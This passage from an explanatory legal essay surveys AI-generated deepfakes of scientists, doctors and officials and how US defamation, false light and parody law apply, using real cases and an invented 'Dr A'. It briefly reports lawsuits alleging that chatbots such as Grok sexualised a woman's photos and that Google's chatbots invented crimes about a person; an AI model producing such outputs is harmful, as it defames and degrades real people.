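# Legal limits on AI-generated impersonation of real experts and officials

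## Who is being imitated, and the five kinds of fake video

A deepfake is a video, image or audio recording generated or altered with AI to show a real person saying or doing something they didn't. Early discussion of deepfakes centred on politicians and celebrities, according to Nature's 2024 article *Scientists are falling victim to deepfake AI video scams*. Scientists, doctors and public officials now appear in them regularly. Christopher Doss, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, told Nature that this happens because people who want to spread misinformation go after the sources that others trust.

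No single law in the United States forbids such recordings. A scientist who finds a fake of herself online has to look to older rules on reputation, fraud and the commercial use of a person's face, and to newer statutes written with AI in mind. Which of them helps her depends on what the fake shows, who made it and why, and the documented cases vary a good deal on all three.

### How little footage a fake needs

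A few seconds of audio are now enough to copy a voice convincingly, with natural intonation, pauses and breathing, according to *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025* (Lyu, 2026). Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who studies synthetic media, explains that newer video models separate a person's identity from their movements, so the same gestures can be applied to any face. The flicker and the warping around the eyes and jaw that once gave fakes away have largely gone. Lyu also cites an estimate by the cybersecurity firm DeepStrike that the number of deepfakes online rose from about 500,000 in 2023 to about 8 million in 2025. That estimate covers all deepfakes, not only those of experts.

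Anyone who lectures or testifies on camera leaves behind far more than a few seconds of footage. Fakes of one British academic drew on a conference talk and his appearance before a parliamentary committee. Making a fake can also be quick. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang built the AI meme machine. Now it's turning on him*, describes a consultant in Minneapolis who needed about five minutes to find photographs of Huang, the former head of the chip company Nvidia, and put him into a music video.

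### Academics and doctors selling supplements

That British academic is David Taylor-Robinson, a children's public health doctor at the University of Liverpool. *Revealed* (2025), an investigation by the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, opens with his case. On 11 August 2025 a colleague emailed to ask whether he knew he was on TikTok. Someone had altered real footage of him so that he appeared to talk about "thermometer leg", supposedly a symptom of menopause in which an overheated woman sticks one leg out from under the blanket. Menopause is not his field. The video ended by recommending a probiotic from Wellness Nest, an American supplements company, and had more than 365,000 views by the time TikTok banned the account.

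TikTok took weeks to ban the account. It first told the university that it saw no violation, then told Taylor-Robinson's family that the videos did break its rules, but it limited their reach and left them up. It banned the account after Full Fact wrote to it on 24 September, and blamed the delay on a moderation error. The same account had posted eight fakes of Duncan Selbie, the former chief executive of the government agency Public Health England, also about menopause, and a crude fake of the Russian economist Natalia Zubarevich that gave her both an American and a British accent. On other accounts, Full Fact found fakes of the Stanford professors Michael Eisenberg and Sean Mackey and the Harvard stress specialist Aditi Nerurkar. All three confirmed that the videos were fake.

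It is unclear who made the videos. Wellness Nest pays people who bring in sales through links to its website, and many of the accounts carried such links. The company told Full Fact that the accounts were "100% unaffiliated" with it. It did not answer when Full Fact asked about a blog that explained how to earn money from the company with deepfakes and whom to impersonate. This is a problem for victims, who can identify and locate the seller but perhaps not the person who made the video.

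Maurice Sholas, a New Orleans doctor who treats children with disabilities, ran into the same difficulty. In *Deepfake Doctors*, a podcast episode from AARP, the American organisation for older people, he describes a TikTok video in which he appeared to sell vitamins K2 and D3. The voice was wrong, but the face was his and his name was legible on the lab coat. Sholas believes the makers picked him to sell to Black Americans. When he objected, they left the video up but added wrinkles and altered his teeth, apparently so they could deny it was him. TikTok acted within hours of a call from a television reporter, but copies had already spread to Instagram and X.

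A friend's husband bought the product because of the video of Sholas. Law firms also pay Sholas for expert opinions, on which opposing lawyers cross-examine him, so his income depends partly on his reputation. He worries that a patient might sue him over advice he never gave. Nature reported that a doctor in India, whose likeness was used to praise a herbal product, similarly feared that his profession's governing bodies might take action against him.

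### Physicists and the comet 3I/ATLAS

Other fakes do not advertise a product. 3I/ATLAS is a comet, the third known object to enter the solar system from interstellar space, and a controversial paper had speculated that it might be artificial. In October 2025, videos spread in which the physicists Michio Kaku and Brian Cox appeared to confirm that it was an alien craft and that NASA was hiding this. The fake Kaku said that NASA had "classified its true origin", but the interview used to make the video contained nothing about aliens. IBTimes UK's *Is AI the Real Threat?* refers to thousands of deceived viewers but gives no view counts. On 28 October both men complained publicly, Kaku about "crazy false claims" in his name and Cox about how slowly YouTube took the videos down.

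Avi Loeb, a Harvard astronomer, is a less straightforward victim because he has suggested that 3I/ATLAS could be a piece of technology, while granting that it is likely natural. From 24 November 2025, a YouTube channel called "Dr. Avi Loeb" used a copy of his face and voice to say that new data left no doubt it was technology. The fake exaggerated his view, whereas Kaku's invented one, and a court might have to decide whether exaggeration hurts a scientist as much. Tangermann's *Someone Used AI to Make a Fake Avi Loeb on YouTube* reports that the channel had 1.4 million views and may have earned $14,000 to $42,000. Both numbers are too high for the Loeb fakes alone because they include earlier videos in which a "Dr. Ricardo Reyes" gave health advice in Tagalog. Loeb wrote that he held the maker liable for defamation.

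The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson opened an episode of his programme StarTalk, released by mid-November 2025, with an AI-generated version of himself who had concluded that the Earth might be flat. The real Tyson then lowered his phone and disowned the fake. The Daily Dot's *Neil deGrasse Tyson shows how AI can be used to mislead* also reports that he jokes about other people's playful parodies, such as a clip that turned him into a baby, and supposes that most makers mean no harm. He worries about viewers who do not realise that a clip is a parody. The actor Terry Crews once texted him to praise a science video that Tyson had never recorded. Tyson estimates that such clips get his science wrong by about 15%, and these errors may be harder to notice than a claim that the Earth is flat.

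Scholars outside the natural sciences have had the same trouble. The political scientist John Mearsheimer, for example, spent months asking YouTube to close 43 channels.

### AI researchers, executives and officials

Documented fakes of AI researchers are scarce. Searches by name for Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Roman Yampolskiy, all prominent in debates about the dangers of AI, found no reported cases. Such fakes may still exist, and these researchers are no harder to copy than a professor of public health.

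Technology executives appear in fakes of nearly every kind. On 28 October 2025, while Jensen Huang was giving an Nvidia keynote, a YouTube channel called "NVIDIA Live" streamed a deepfake of him inviting viewers to send cryptocurrency. At one point the fake had about 95,000 viewers while the real speech had 12,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Fake Nvidia GTC stream hosting deepfake Jensen Huang crypto scam*, though TechSpot suspects that some of the 95,000 were bots.

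A year later, when Huang resigned amid a scandal over his private life, the fakes were mostly jokes. Mollman reports that a version of a scene from *The Matrix* with Huang as the hero passed 7.7 million views on X. *Jensen Huang, meet Bollywood. AI parody clips of Nvidia ex-boss spark titters* (2026), an AFP story, adds that many of the clips circulated without an AI label. Zohaib Ahmed, who runs the detection company Resemble AI, told AFP that they were still easy to spot. A more serious item was an audio file of Huang's wife, which the watchdog NewsGuard judged to be fabricated.

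Consent is an important difference between two cases of people impersonating Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. PetaPixel's *People Are Making AI Videos of Sam Altman Stealing Content* (2025) describes how Altman let every user of OpenAI's video app Sora 2 use his likeness, and users promptly made clips of him stealing. The film-maker Adam Bhala Lough had no such permission when he hired an actor in India and built a fake Altman for a documentary. He spoke openly about it to Fortune (2026).

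The clearest case involving a technology official is that of George Freeman, a British Conservative member of parliament and former technology minister. In October 2025 a fake video showed him announcing that he was joining the rival party Reform UK. Full Fact's *Video of George Freeman MP announcing defection to Reform UK is fake* traced the pictures to a coronavirus update that Freeman had posted in April 2020. *Fake AI video of Norfolk MP sparks police action* (Robson and Sennitt, 2025) reports that the anonymous maker said the video was meant to show that people cannot tell fact from fiction. Freeman recounts in *I was the victim of an AI deepfake* that after he issued a denial, some people asked whether the denial was also fake.

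Fake videos in India have depicted government leaders. In July 2026 the commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, complained to the police about a deepfake made from his remarks to reporters outside parliament, according to Prokerala's *Piyush Goyal files police complaint over AI-generated deepfake video*. In October fraudsters ran Facebook and Instagram advertisements in which the prime minister and the heads of state governments appeared to promote welfare schemes that did not exist. People who believed the advertisements lost money, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Deepfake Ads of PM, CMS Used To Dupe Public* (2026).

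### Dr A and the five videos

This section uses an invented case because real ones differ in too many ways at once to show what a given law does. Dr A is a computer scientist who has told a legislature that a certain kind of AI system is unsafe. The hearing is on video, so anyone can copy her face and voice.

- Video 1 is a realistic fake in which Dr A recants and says that her testimony was wrong. Freeman's false defection is the nearest real parallel, since there too a public person appeared to give up a known position.
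- Video 2 is a fake of Dr A that carries a label calling it satire. Lough's film, open about its false Altman, comes close.
- Video 3 is satire as well, and realistic, but has no label. Many of the Huang clips travelled in this form.
- Video 4 has Dr A endorse a product, as the false Taylor-Robinson and the false Sholas did.
- Video 5 shows the real head of a government agency announcing a rule that does not exist. The Indian welfare advertisements are the closest match.

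Most documented fakes of experts resemble Video 4. This may be partly because sellers need a large audience, which includes journalists and the victim's friends. A false recantation sent to a dozen legislators the night before a vote would leave much less evidence. A video can also change categories. Video 2 becomes Video 3 if someone crops off the label and reposts it.

### Some legal basics

A fake can lead to a civil case, a criminal case or both. In a civil case, the injured person sues, and the court can order the maker to pay money (damages) or to stop (an injunction). In a criminal case, the government, not the victim, decides whether to prosecute. It must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and can seek a fine or prison. *Norfolk Tory MP told fake video is not a crime* (White, 2025) reports that Norfolk police first treated the Freeman video as a possible crime and later told Freeman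 that it was not one. A victim may still be able to sue in such a case, but must be able to find the defendant.

In the United States, state law governs most claims about reputation and the use of a person's face, so Dr A's chances may depend on where she lives or sues. Federal law covers other areas, including trademarks, the impersonation of federal officers, and online services' general immunity for what their users post. A valid federal statute overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and the Constitution overrides both.

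The most relevant part of the Constitution is the First Amendment, which bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech. It restrains Congress and the states but not private companies, so TikTok may delete any of the five videos. It can also limit lawsuits between private people. Alabama's courts held otherwise when a jury awarded a city commissioner $500,000 over a newspaper advertisement that contained errors, but the Supreme Court rejected their view in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). A court uses state power when it orders a speaker to pay, whoever brought the case, and a large award can silence people as well as a fine can. If Dr A sues over Video 3, its maker can therefore raise the First Amendment against her, just as he could against a prosecutor.

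Speech does not lose First Amendment protection merely because it is false. Six of the nine justices took that view in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), when the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals. The government has long been able to punish some kinds of falsehood, such as fraud and defamation, within limits. A law that singles out speech for its content and goes beyond those established categories usually has to pass strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test for a speech law, and few laws do. The government must show that the law serves a compelling aim by the least restrictive means. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), on violent video games, the Court said the state must also identify an actual problem and show that restricting speech is necessary to solve it.

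Suppose Dr A's state, alarmed by Video 1, bans all realistic AI videos of people who have testified before its legislature. Protecting legislators from forged testimony is probably a compelling aim. But the ban also covers Video 2, whose label tells viewers what they are watching, and the state would have to explain why a narrower law, limited to fakes that deceive and do harm, would not have been enough. A court would probably strike down the ban because it covers more than it needs to.

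## Defamation: when invented words harm an expert's reputation

Dr A's state can deal with Video 1, the fake in which she recants her testimony, without a new statute because every state lets people sue for defamation. Defamation is a false statement of fact about a person, communicated to others, that harms the person's reputation. Many of the cases use the older word libel, which means defamation in writing or another lasting form.

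*Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, lists what a plaintiff has to prove: the defendant communicated something to at least one other person, it was a false statement of fact about her, the defendant was at fault to the degree the law requires, and her reputation suffered. Dr A can easily prove the first element, because a video emailed to a dozen legislators is enough. Her face and name also make clear that the video is about her.

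### Invented words as false statements of fact

The false claim in Video 1 is that Dr A said an AI system is safe. The video conveys this even though its maker never asserts anything about Dr A in his own voice. The fake Dr A's claim that the system is safe may be an opinion, and might even be correct.

The leading case on invented words is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991). Jeffrey Masson was a psychoanalyst who lost his job at the Sigmund Freud Archives after he turned against Freudian psychology. The journalist Janet Malcolm taped more than 40 hours of interviews with him and wrote an article, later a book, that quoted him at length. Masson sued over six passages that did not match the tapes. One quoted him as calling himself an "intellectual gigolo" whom senior analysts enjoyed in private but would not take out in public. On tape he had said only that he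 was too junior for them to be seen with.

The Court described two ways an invented quotation can injure someone. It can attribute a false factual claim to the speaker, as when an official appears to admit to a criminal conviction he does not have. It can also suggest a bad character or an attitude the speaker does not hold, simply because he appears to have said it. The Court's example was John Lennon's remark that the Beatles were more popular than Jesus. If a reporter had made it up, the quotation could have harmed Lennon's reputation whether or not the Beatles were more popular. The justices added that people readily believe a speaker who condemns himself, since few of us admit to faults we don't have. A convincing video probably strengthens this effect, because viewers seem to see the speaker making the admission.

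The Court held, however, that a deliberately altered quotation counts as a knowing falsehood only if the alteration results in "a material change in the meaning". It rejected Masson's argument that any deliberate change beyond a correction of grammar should qualify, because journalists tidy up speech all the time. Masson had told Malcolm that he took the name Moussaieff because he "just liked it", and she quoted him as saying that "it sounded better". The Court thought this difference immaterial, but found that a jury could see a material difference in the other five passages. It also rejected the appeals court's more lenient rule, which would have protected any altered quotation that was a "rational interpretation" of the real one.

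Video 1 easily meets this test because it reverses what Dr A told the legislature. Even if she had conceded at the hearing that she tested only one version of the system, the maker could not defend his fake as an interpretation of that concession, because he presents the words as hers. The fake of the astronomer Avi Loeb, which exaggerated his real view of the comet 3I/ATLAS, is a closer case. But a scientist's reputation depends partly on not overstating the evidence, so a court could well find the change material. The clips that slightly misstate Neil deGrasse Tyson's science might not meet the test.

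Calling a fabricated recantation an opinion does not automatically protect its maker from a defamation claim. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), which concerned a newspaper column implying that a high-school wrestling coach had lied under oath, the Supreme Court declined to exempt everything labeled as opinion, because an opinion can imply a factual claim. A blogger can safely write that Dr A's arguments are weak, but a person who fabricates her agreement has made a factual claim that anyone can check against the record.

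### Fault, and when an expert becomes a public figure

*New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) also set the standard of fault for defamation claims by public officials. An official must prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant published the statement knowing it was false or with reckless disregard for whether it was. The term doesn't refer to spite, and the *Masson* Court advised judges to avoid it in jury instructions. Carelessness isn't enough, and the Times won even though it had failed to check the advertisement at issue against stories in its own files. Under *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), reckless disregard requires that the defendant in fact "entertained serious doubts" about the truth. The official must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

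The Court extended the rule to public figures in 1967 but declined to apply it to private people in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974). States may set their own standard for private plaintiffs as long as they require some fault, and they usually choose negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The Court treated public figures differently because they have better access to the media to answer a lie and have generally invited attention. The justices conceded in a footnote that the ability to reply has limits, because "the truth rarely catches up with a lie".

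A few people are public figures for all purposes, and Tyson is probably one. More often, according to *Gertz*, people become public figures for a particular controversy because they have "thrust themselves to the forefront" of it to influence the outcome.

Most researchers have not taken a prominent part in a public debate. In 1975 Senator William Proxmire gave his Golden Fleece Award, a mock prize for wasting public money, over federal grants for Ronald Hutchinson's research on the emotional behaviour of animals. Hutchinson sued. The lower courts called him a public figure because he had won the grants, local newspapers had reported them, and the press had carried his reply to the senator. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979). Hutchinson's papers reached a small group of specialists, he had taken no prominent part in any debate about public spending, and he gained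 access to the press only after the attack. The Court said that defendants cannot "create their own defense by making the claimant a public figure". A viral fake of an obscure scientist therefore does not by itself make that scientist a public figure.

Dr A is in a different position because she went to a legislature to influence a decision. If she volunteered to testify, wrote newspaper articles and campaigned for a bill, a court would very likely treat her as a public figure in the debate about AI safety. A single appearance to answer technical questions is weaker evidence of that status, and an expert who testifies under subpoena has an even better argument that she is a private figure. In *Wolston v. Reader's Digest* (1979), the Court held that a man who had failed to appear before a grand jury did not become a public figure through the publicity that followed. The Court also explained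 in *Time v. Firestone* (1976), a case about a much-reported divorce, that not every subject that interests the public is a public controversy.

The status also applies only to the controversy in question. Ringside News, a wrestling site, reports a 2026 example in which a judge found, at an early stage of a dispute over a doctor's treatment of a former wrestling-company employee, that the doctor was not a general public figure. He might be well known in alternative medicine, but the accusations did not concern that wider field. By the same reasoning, Dr A could be a public figure in a suit over Video 1 and a private person in a suit over Video 4, which shows her endorsing a product.

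### The maker and the people who share the video

Dr A's status hardly matters in a claim against the maker, who knows that she never spoke the words because he fabricated the recording. Malcolm, by contrast, maintained that some of Masson's quotations came from unrecorded conversations, and she eventually won. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, a jury in a second trial found some of the quotations false and one defamatory, but did not find the recklessness that the law required. The maker of a deepfake has no such conversation to point to, and Quinn Emanuel notes that his prompts and the tool's outputs may survive as evidence. His best defence is probably that he meant the video as an obvious joke.

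A legislator's aide might receive Video 1, believe it and forward it to the whole committee. If Dr A is a public figure, the aide is not liable, even if a minute's search would have exposed the fake. If she is a private person, the aide's negligence may be enough for liability. Courts assess each defendant's state of mind separately. In *Masson*, the Supreme Court left it to the appeals court to consider whether the magazine and the book publisher, Knopf, had actual malice of their own. Knopf had known of Masson's complaints before it printed the book.

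It therefore makes sense for Dr A to send a denial quickly to everyone spreading the video. Anyone who reposts the video after reading a credible denial will find it harder to claim that they had no doubts. The denial helps less against someone who only leaves an old post up, because courts usually judge fault at the time of publication. Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms, also protects many users who only share what someone else made.

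### A fake that is calm and respectable

More basically, defamation law does not cover a false attribution that leaves the expert's reputation unharmed. Suppose the maker drops the recantation and has Dr A explain, calmly and competently, that the AI system is safe enough to use. The maker knows the attribution is false, and legislators believe she said it. But many capable researchers hold this view, so it is hard to see how attributing it to her disgraces her. California's statute, which the *Masson* Court quoted, requires a libel to expose a person to "hatred, contempt, ridicule, or obloquy", cause others to shun them, or tend to injure them in their occupation. Other states use similar tests.

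Dr A's chances of success may depend on what the fake has her say. If it has her admit that she never ran the tests she described, it portrays her as guilty of misconduct, and she has a strong case. If it has her explain that newer data changed her mind, it shows her doing what scientists are supposed to do. Her lawyers could still argue that she would lose work because she appears to have changed sides, for instance with organisations that hire her for her known position, but they would need evidence of that.

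They could also argue about whose opinion of her counts. In *Jews for Jesus v. Rapp* (2008), a Jewish woman denied a newsletter's report that she had accepted the beliefs of Jews for Jesus, an evangelical Christian organisation. Many Americans respect those beliefs, but the Florida Supreme Court held that a statement can be defamatory if it lowers someone in the eyes of a substantial and respectable minority of the community. Dr A could point to colleagues who would regard her recantation as a betrayal. This argument might work in Florida, though a judge elsewhere could ask what the community as a whole would think.

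DeAndrea Salvador, a North Carolina state senator, has brought the real lawsuit closest to this problem. In 2018 she gave a TED Talk on making energy affordable for poor families. A Brazilian agency, DM9, used the footage in an advertisement for Whirlpool's Consul appliances and added a line about São Paulo that seemed to be in her voice, as Axios' *North Carolina senator sues over AI-generated likeness in Whirlpool ad* (2025) describes. Although energy-efficient appliances are not shameful in themselves, Salvador alleges that the advertisement "subjected her to ridicule and embarrassment", according to Route Fifty's *North Carolina lawmaker sues over AI-generated ad campaign* (2025), and distorted the public's understanding of her policies.

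The North Carolina state senator suing over an AI-manipulated ad may not be claiming defamation. Courthouse News' *North Carolina state senator sues over AI-manipulated ad* (2025) lists claims for misappropriation of her likeness, unfair trade practices and violations of federal trademark law. Only Hoodline's *Charlotte Senator Snags Early Win In AI Deepfake Ad Showdown* (2026), an AI-assisted local news report, adds a defamation claim. Her lawyers may have preferred the other claims because they don't require showing that the words disgraced her.

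The philosopher James Ravi Kirkpatrick (2026) argues in *Deepfakes at Face Value* that a deepfake can wrong a person without harming her, much as a trespasser wrongs a landowner even if he damages nothing. On his view, people have an interest in being the sole origin of the actions and performances attributed to them. He bases the argument on a pornographic fake that only its maker will ever know about, and he concedes that some readers will not share his intuition about it. If he is right, the calm fake of Dr A is a wrong that defamation cannot remedy, since defamation compensates only for damage to reputation.

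### How far false light fills the gap

False light is a privacy claim for publicity that gives a highly offensive false impression of someone. It does not require damage to reputation, so it seems better suited than defamation to a calm fake that leaves the expert's reputation intact. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, extends it to major misrepresentations of a person's beliefs. A scientist might have a claim if a fake showed her abandoning a position she has defended for years.

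She would still face two difficulties. False light requires publicity, which normally means communication to the public at large, so a video sent privately to a dozen legislators could support a defamation claim but not a false light claim. A judge may also decide that no reasonable person would be highly offended to be credited with a mainstream opinion. Fault would be easier to prove. In *Time v. Hill* (1967), the Supreme Court required actual malice for a claim of this kind, whether or not the plaintiff was famous, and the maker of a deepfake meets that standard by knowing the words are invented.

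Courts in Texas (*Cain v. Hearst*, 1994), Florida (the *Rapp* case), Colorado, Minnesota and North Carolina have refused to recognise false light claims. A common objection is that false light mostly duplicates defamation without defamation's protections for speech. New York and Virginia limit this kind of privacy claim to statutes on the commercial use of a person's name or picture. Most other states, including California, accept false light. Salvador lives in North Carolina, so she could not bring a false light claim under her own state's law.

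### What a scientist's case costs: Mann v. Steyn

Even a strong defamation claim can cost more to pursue than it recovers. The climate scientist Michael Mann sued two writers and their publishers in 2012. Rand Simberg, writing on a blog of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank, had compared Mann with Jerry Sandusky, a football coach at the same university who had sexually abused children. He wrote that Mann had "molested and tortured data". Mark Steyn cited the post in National Review and called Mann's research "fraudulent", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) recounts. Simberg and Steyn insulted Mann rather than inventing quotes from him, but the same defamation law applies to both.

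At the 2024 trial, both writers argued that they had only stated opinions. The jury found them liable. Lyrissa Lidsky, a law professor, told Fortune (2024) that the jurors had clearly concluded that the writers recklessly disregarded the falsity of their statements. The jury awarded Mann $1 in compensation from each writer, plus punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, of $1,000 against Simberg and $1 million against Steyn. In March 2025 the judge, Alfred Irving, called the $1 million "grossly excessive" and cut it to $5,000, the most that Steyn's law firm, Schaerr Jaffe (2025), had argued the Constitution would allow.

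This left Mann with $6,002. But The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sanctions Award to Defendants in Mann v. Steyn Defamation Case* (2026) reports that the judge ordered him to pay about $1 million in legal fees, $530,000 to National Review and $477,000 to Simberg, because they had got some of his claims dismissed. The order was based on the District of Columbia's anti-SLAPP law. Many states have similar laws, which let people sued over speech on public issues seek an early dismissal and recover their costs. National Review later waived its share in return for Mann dropping his claims against it.

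Mann also had trouble proving his losses. He said the articles had cost him research grants, but his lawyers showed the jury a chart that put one lost grant at $9.7 million when the correct figure was $112,000. Irving found that Mann and his lawyers had acted in bad faith, and in January 2026 he confirmed sanctions of about $28,000. Dr A would also find losses hard to prove, since funders rarely say that they rejected someone because of a video. Courts sometimes presume damage without proof. A plaintiff who proves actual malice can obtain this presumption more easily, but Mann's jury found actual malice and still put his losses at $2.

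The case isn't over. Mann (2025), in *Update on NRO Defamation Litigation*, stressed that the jury's finding of defamation still stood. In late January 2026, a commentator hostile to Mann asked in Hot Air's *Mann v. Steyn* (2026) whether the case was finally ready for appeal.

### Finding the maker and stopping the video

Mann knew whom to sue, but the people who make deepfakes are often anonymous. A victim then has to sue a "John Doe" and ask the court to order a platform or internet provider to identify the defendant. In January 2026, three women in Arizona sued three named men and 50 unnamed defendants over AI-generated pornography, according to AI Law Wiki's *News-AI-ModelForge-Instagram-Lawsuit-2026* (2026).

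The First Amendment protects anonymous speech, so many courts require some evidence before they unmask a speaker. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), for example, the Delaware Supreme Court required a defamation plaintiff to produce enough evidence to reach trial on every element of the claim within the plaintiff's control. Dr A could probably meet this standard with the official recording of the hearing and a sworn statement that she never recanted. But an order to unmask the speaker may yield only a false name and a disposable email address, while the deadline for suing, often a year or two, may already be running.

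A maker abroad creates a further problem because a court needs authority over the defendant. Salvador knows whom she is suing, but Whirlpool and the advertising group Omnicom argue that the North Carolina court has no jurisdiction because neither is headquartered in the state and the advertisement was aimed at Brazilians. In May 2026, nine months after she sued, the judge allowed her to request some documents and question up to five witnesses, but only about jurisdiction, according to Hoodline.

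Dr A may most want an order to take Video 1 down before the legislature votes, but she is unlikely to get one. American courts regard a ban on speech before trial as a prior restraint, which the First Amendment almost always forbids, and traditionally leave defamation victims to claim damages afterwards. Once a court has found a statement defamatory, many judges will forbid the defendant to repeat it, but the order must be narrow. In *Tory v. Cochran* (2005), a trial judge had permanently forbidden a man to speak publicly about the lawyer Johnnie Cochran, favourably or not. The Supreme Court set the order aside after Cochran died, without deciding when a narrower one would be allowed. An order after trial to delete one fabricated video would be much easier to defend, but it would come too late for the vote.

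### Deepfake suits in 2025 and 2026

Courts have had little chance to apply these rules to deepfakes. In the best-known recent verdict, a Miami jury in December 2025 found the blogger Milagro Cooper liable to the rapper Megan Thee Stallion on separate claims for defamation and for promoting a sexual deepfake of her. The verdict is less relevant here because the defamation was Cooper's accusation that the rapper had lied under oath about being shot, as Local 10's *Miami jury finds Milagro Gramz liable for defaming Megan Thee Stallion* (2025) explains.

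The case shows how a procedural rule can put a verdict at risk. Good Morning America (2025) reported that Florida requires plaintiffs to notify a media defendant at least five days before suing for defamation, and that the jury had classed Cooper as a media defendant. The judge therefore struck out the $16,000 awarded for defamation, which left $59,000. In 2026 she decided that Cooper was not entitled to the notice and reinstated the defamation verdict, according to Complex's *Megan Thee Stallion Gets Defamation Verdict Against Milagro Cooper Reinstated*. She refused to add an injunction.

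In *Doe v. xAI*, a class action filed in California in January 2026, the plaintiff argues that fake images can themselves be defamatory. She alleges that xAI's chatbot, Grok, turned photographs she had posted into sexualised pictures that gave the false impression that someone had really photographed her that way. This resembles the argument in *Masson*, with an invented event in place of an invented quotation. If the court accepts it, the reasoning should extend to a video of a speech that never took place.

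It is difficult to establish that an AI company is at fault for a defamatory output, because the company did not choose the words and may not know they exist. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court rejected the argument that merely releasing software that can fabricate statements amounts to negligence or actual malice. The activist Robby Starbuck has got further with his suit against Google, whose chatbots allegedly accused him of invented crimes. He says he warned Google repeatedly over two years. Claims Journal (2026) reported that a Delaware judge let his suit proceed in July 2026 but left the most novel questions for later. One of them is his allegation, which he says came from the chatbot itself, that Google deliberately built in a bias against him. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, calls this a "sensational" theory of actual malice.

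Some disputes have not gone beyond a lawyer's letter. In August 2026 Derrick Van Orden, a Republican congressman from Wisconsin, posted a deepfake that showed his Democratic opponent, Rebecca Cooke, saying she wanted to "take advantage of as much corruption as possible". Saying that would disgrace almost anyone, so Cooke would not face Dr A's difficulty that the invented opinion was a respectable one, but she would have to show that viewers took the words seriously. Her lawyers demanded that he stop, and Walker (2026), in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats*, reports that he answered with an AI-generated video of a duck yelling "cease and desist".

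## Parody: what a reasonable viewer would believe

The maker of a deepfake will often answer a defamation suit by saying that it was a parody, an imitation meant to mock or comment. The First Amendment protects parody, and the broader category of satire, because defamation requires a false statement of fact, and someone who recognises a joke doesn't take it as fact. Defamation law has no separate exemption for either, so calling a deepfake a parody does not protect its maker if a reasonable person would believe it.

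The Supreme Court of Texas, in *New Times, Inc. v. Isaacks* (2004), traced this rule to older cases about insults. In *Greenbelt v. Bresler* (1970), a newspaper had reported that people at public meetings called a man's bargaining position "blackmail". The U.S. Supreme Court held that even a careless reader would have taken the word as an exaggeration, not an accusation of crime. A federal appeals court extended the reasoning to fiction in *Pring v. Penthouse* (1982). The magazine had run a story about a Miss Wyoming who performed sexual acts during the Miss America pageant, and the real Miss Wyoming won at trial. The appeals court threw her case out because the story described something physically impossible. It asked whether a reader could reasonably understand the passages as "describing actual facts about the plaintiff", and said the publisher's label for the story, whether fiction, humour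 or anything else, did not settle the question.

For a video, this becomes the reasonable-viewer test: would a reasonable viewer, seeing the whole work in context, take it as stating actual facts?

### Why Falwell could not sue for distress instead

The best-known parody case is the US Supreme Court's *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). In November 1983 Hustler, a pornographic magazine, parodied advertisements for the liqueur Campari in which celebrities talked about their "first time", meaning their first taste of the drink. Hustler copied the layout and invented an interview in which Jerry Falwell, a nationally known minister and political commentator, said his first time was a drunken encounter with his mother in an outhouse. Small print at the bottom read "ad parody - not to be taken seriously", and the table of contents listed the page as fiction.

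Falwell sued for libel, invasion of privacy and intentional infliction of emotional distress. The judge rejected the privacy claim, and the jury rejected the libel claim because no one could reasonably have understood the page as describing real events. But the jury awarded him $100,000 for emotional distress, plus $50,000 in punitive damages each from the magazine and its publisher, Larry Flynt. A plaintiff can win an emotional distress claim by showing that the defendant deliberately or recklessly caused severe suffering through outrageous conduct, whether or not anyone believed the words. Flynt had more or less admitted the intent, testifying that he wanted to settle a score and to "assassinate" Falwell's integrity.

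The Supreme Court reversed the award without dissent. Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that a speaker's bad motive does not remove First Amendment protection in public debate. If it did, political cartoonists would regularly be liable, since they often intend to hurt their subjects. He cited Thomas Nast, who attacked the corrupt New York politician William "Boss" Tweed in Harper's Weekly. Falwell argued that the Hustler page was so outrageous that the Court could treat it differently from an ordinary cartoon. Rehnquist agreed that it was much inferior to Nast's work, but he doubted that anyone could find a principled way to distinguish the two. He reasoned that jurors told to punish outrageous speech would punish speech they disliked.

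A public figure or official who sues over a parody for emotional distress must prove a false statement of fact made with actual malice, just as in a libel case. This rule stops plaintiffs from using a different claim to get around the limits on defamation suits. It protects the maker of a convincing fake less, because the justices accepted the jury's finding that nobody would believe the Hustler page and so had no reason to consider believable parodies.

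### Readers who miss the joke

Texas judges had to consider what a reasonable reader would believe about a satirical news story. In 1999 a teacher near Dallas asked for scary stories, and 13-year-old Christopher Beamon wrote one about shooting a teacher and two classmates. He got full marks. The principal called the authorities, and Judge Darlene Whitten ordered the boy into juvenile detention, where he spent five days. The district attorney, Bruce Isaacks, declined to prosecute. The Dallas Observer then published an invented news report in which officials jailed a six-year-old girl for a book report on the children's book *Where the Wild Things Are*. It quoted Whitten as saying that it was time "to stop treating kids like children", and had Isaacks say that he had considered trying the girl as an adult, but that even Texas had limits. Both officials sued for libel.

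Some people had believed the story. The plaintiffs' lawyer said they included lawyers, college professors and other journalists, according to The Vindicator's *High court*. In 2002 an appeals court let the suit continue. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which supports journalists in legal disputes, reported that the judges pointed to the "News" heading, the real names and the believable quotations.

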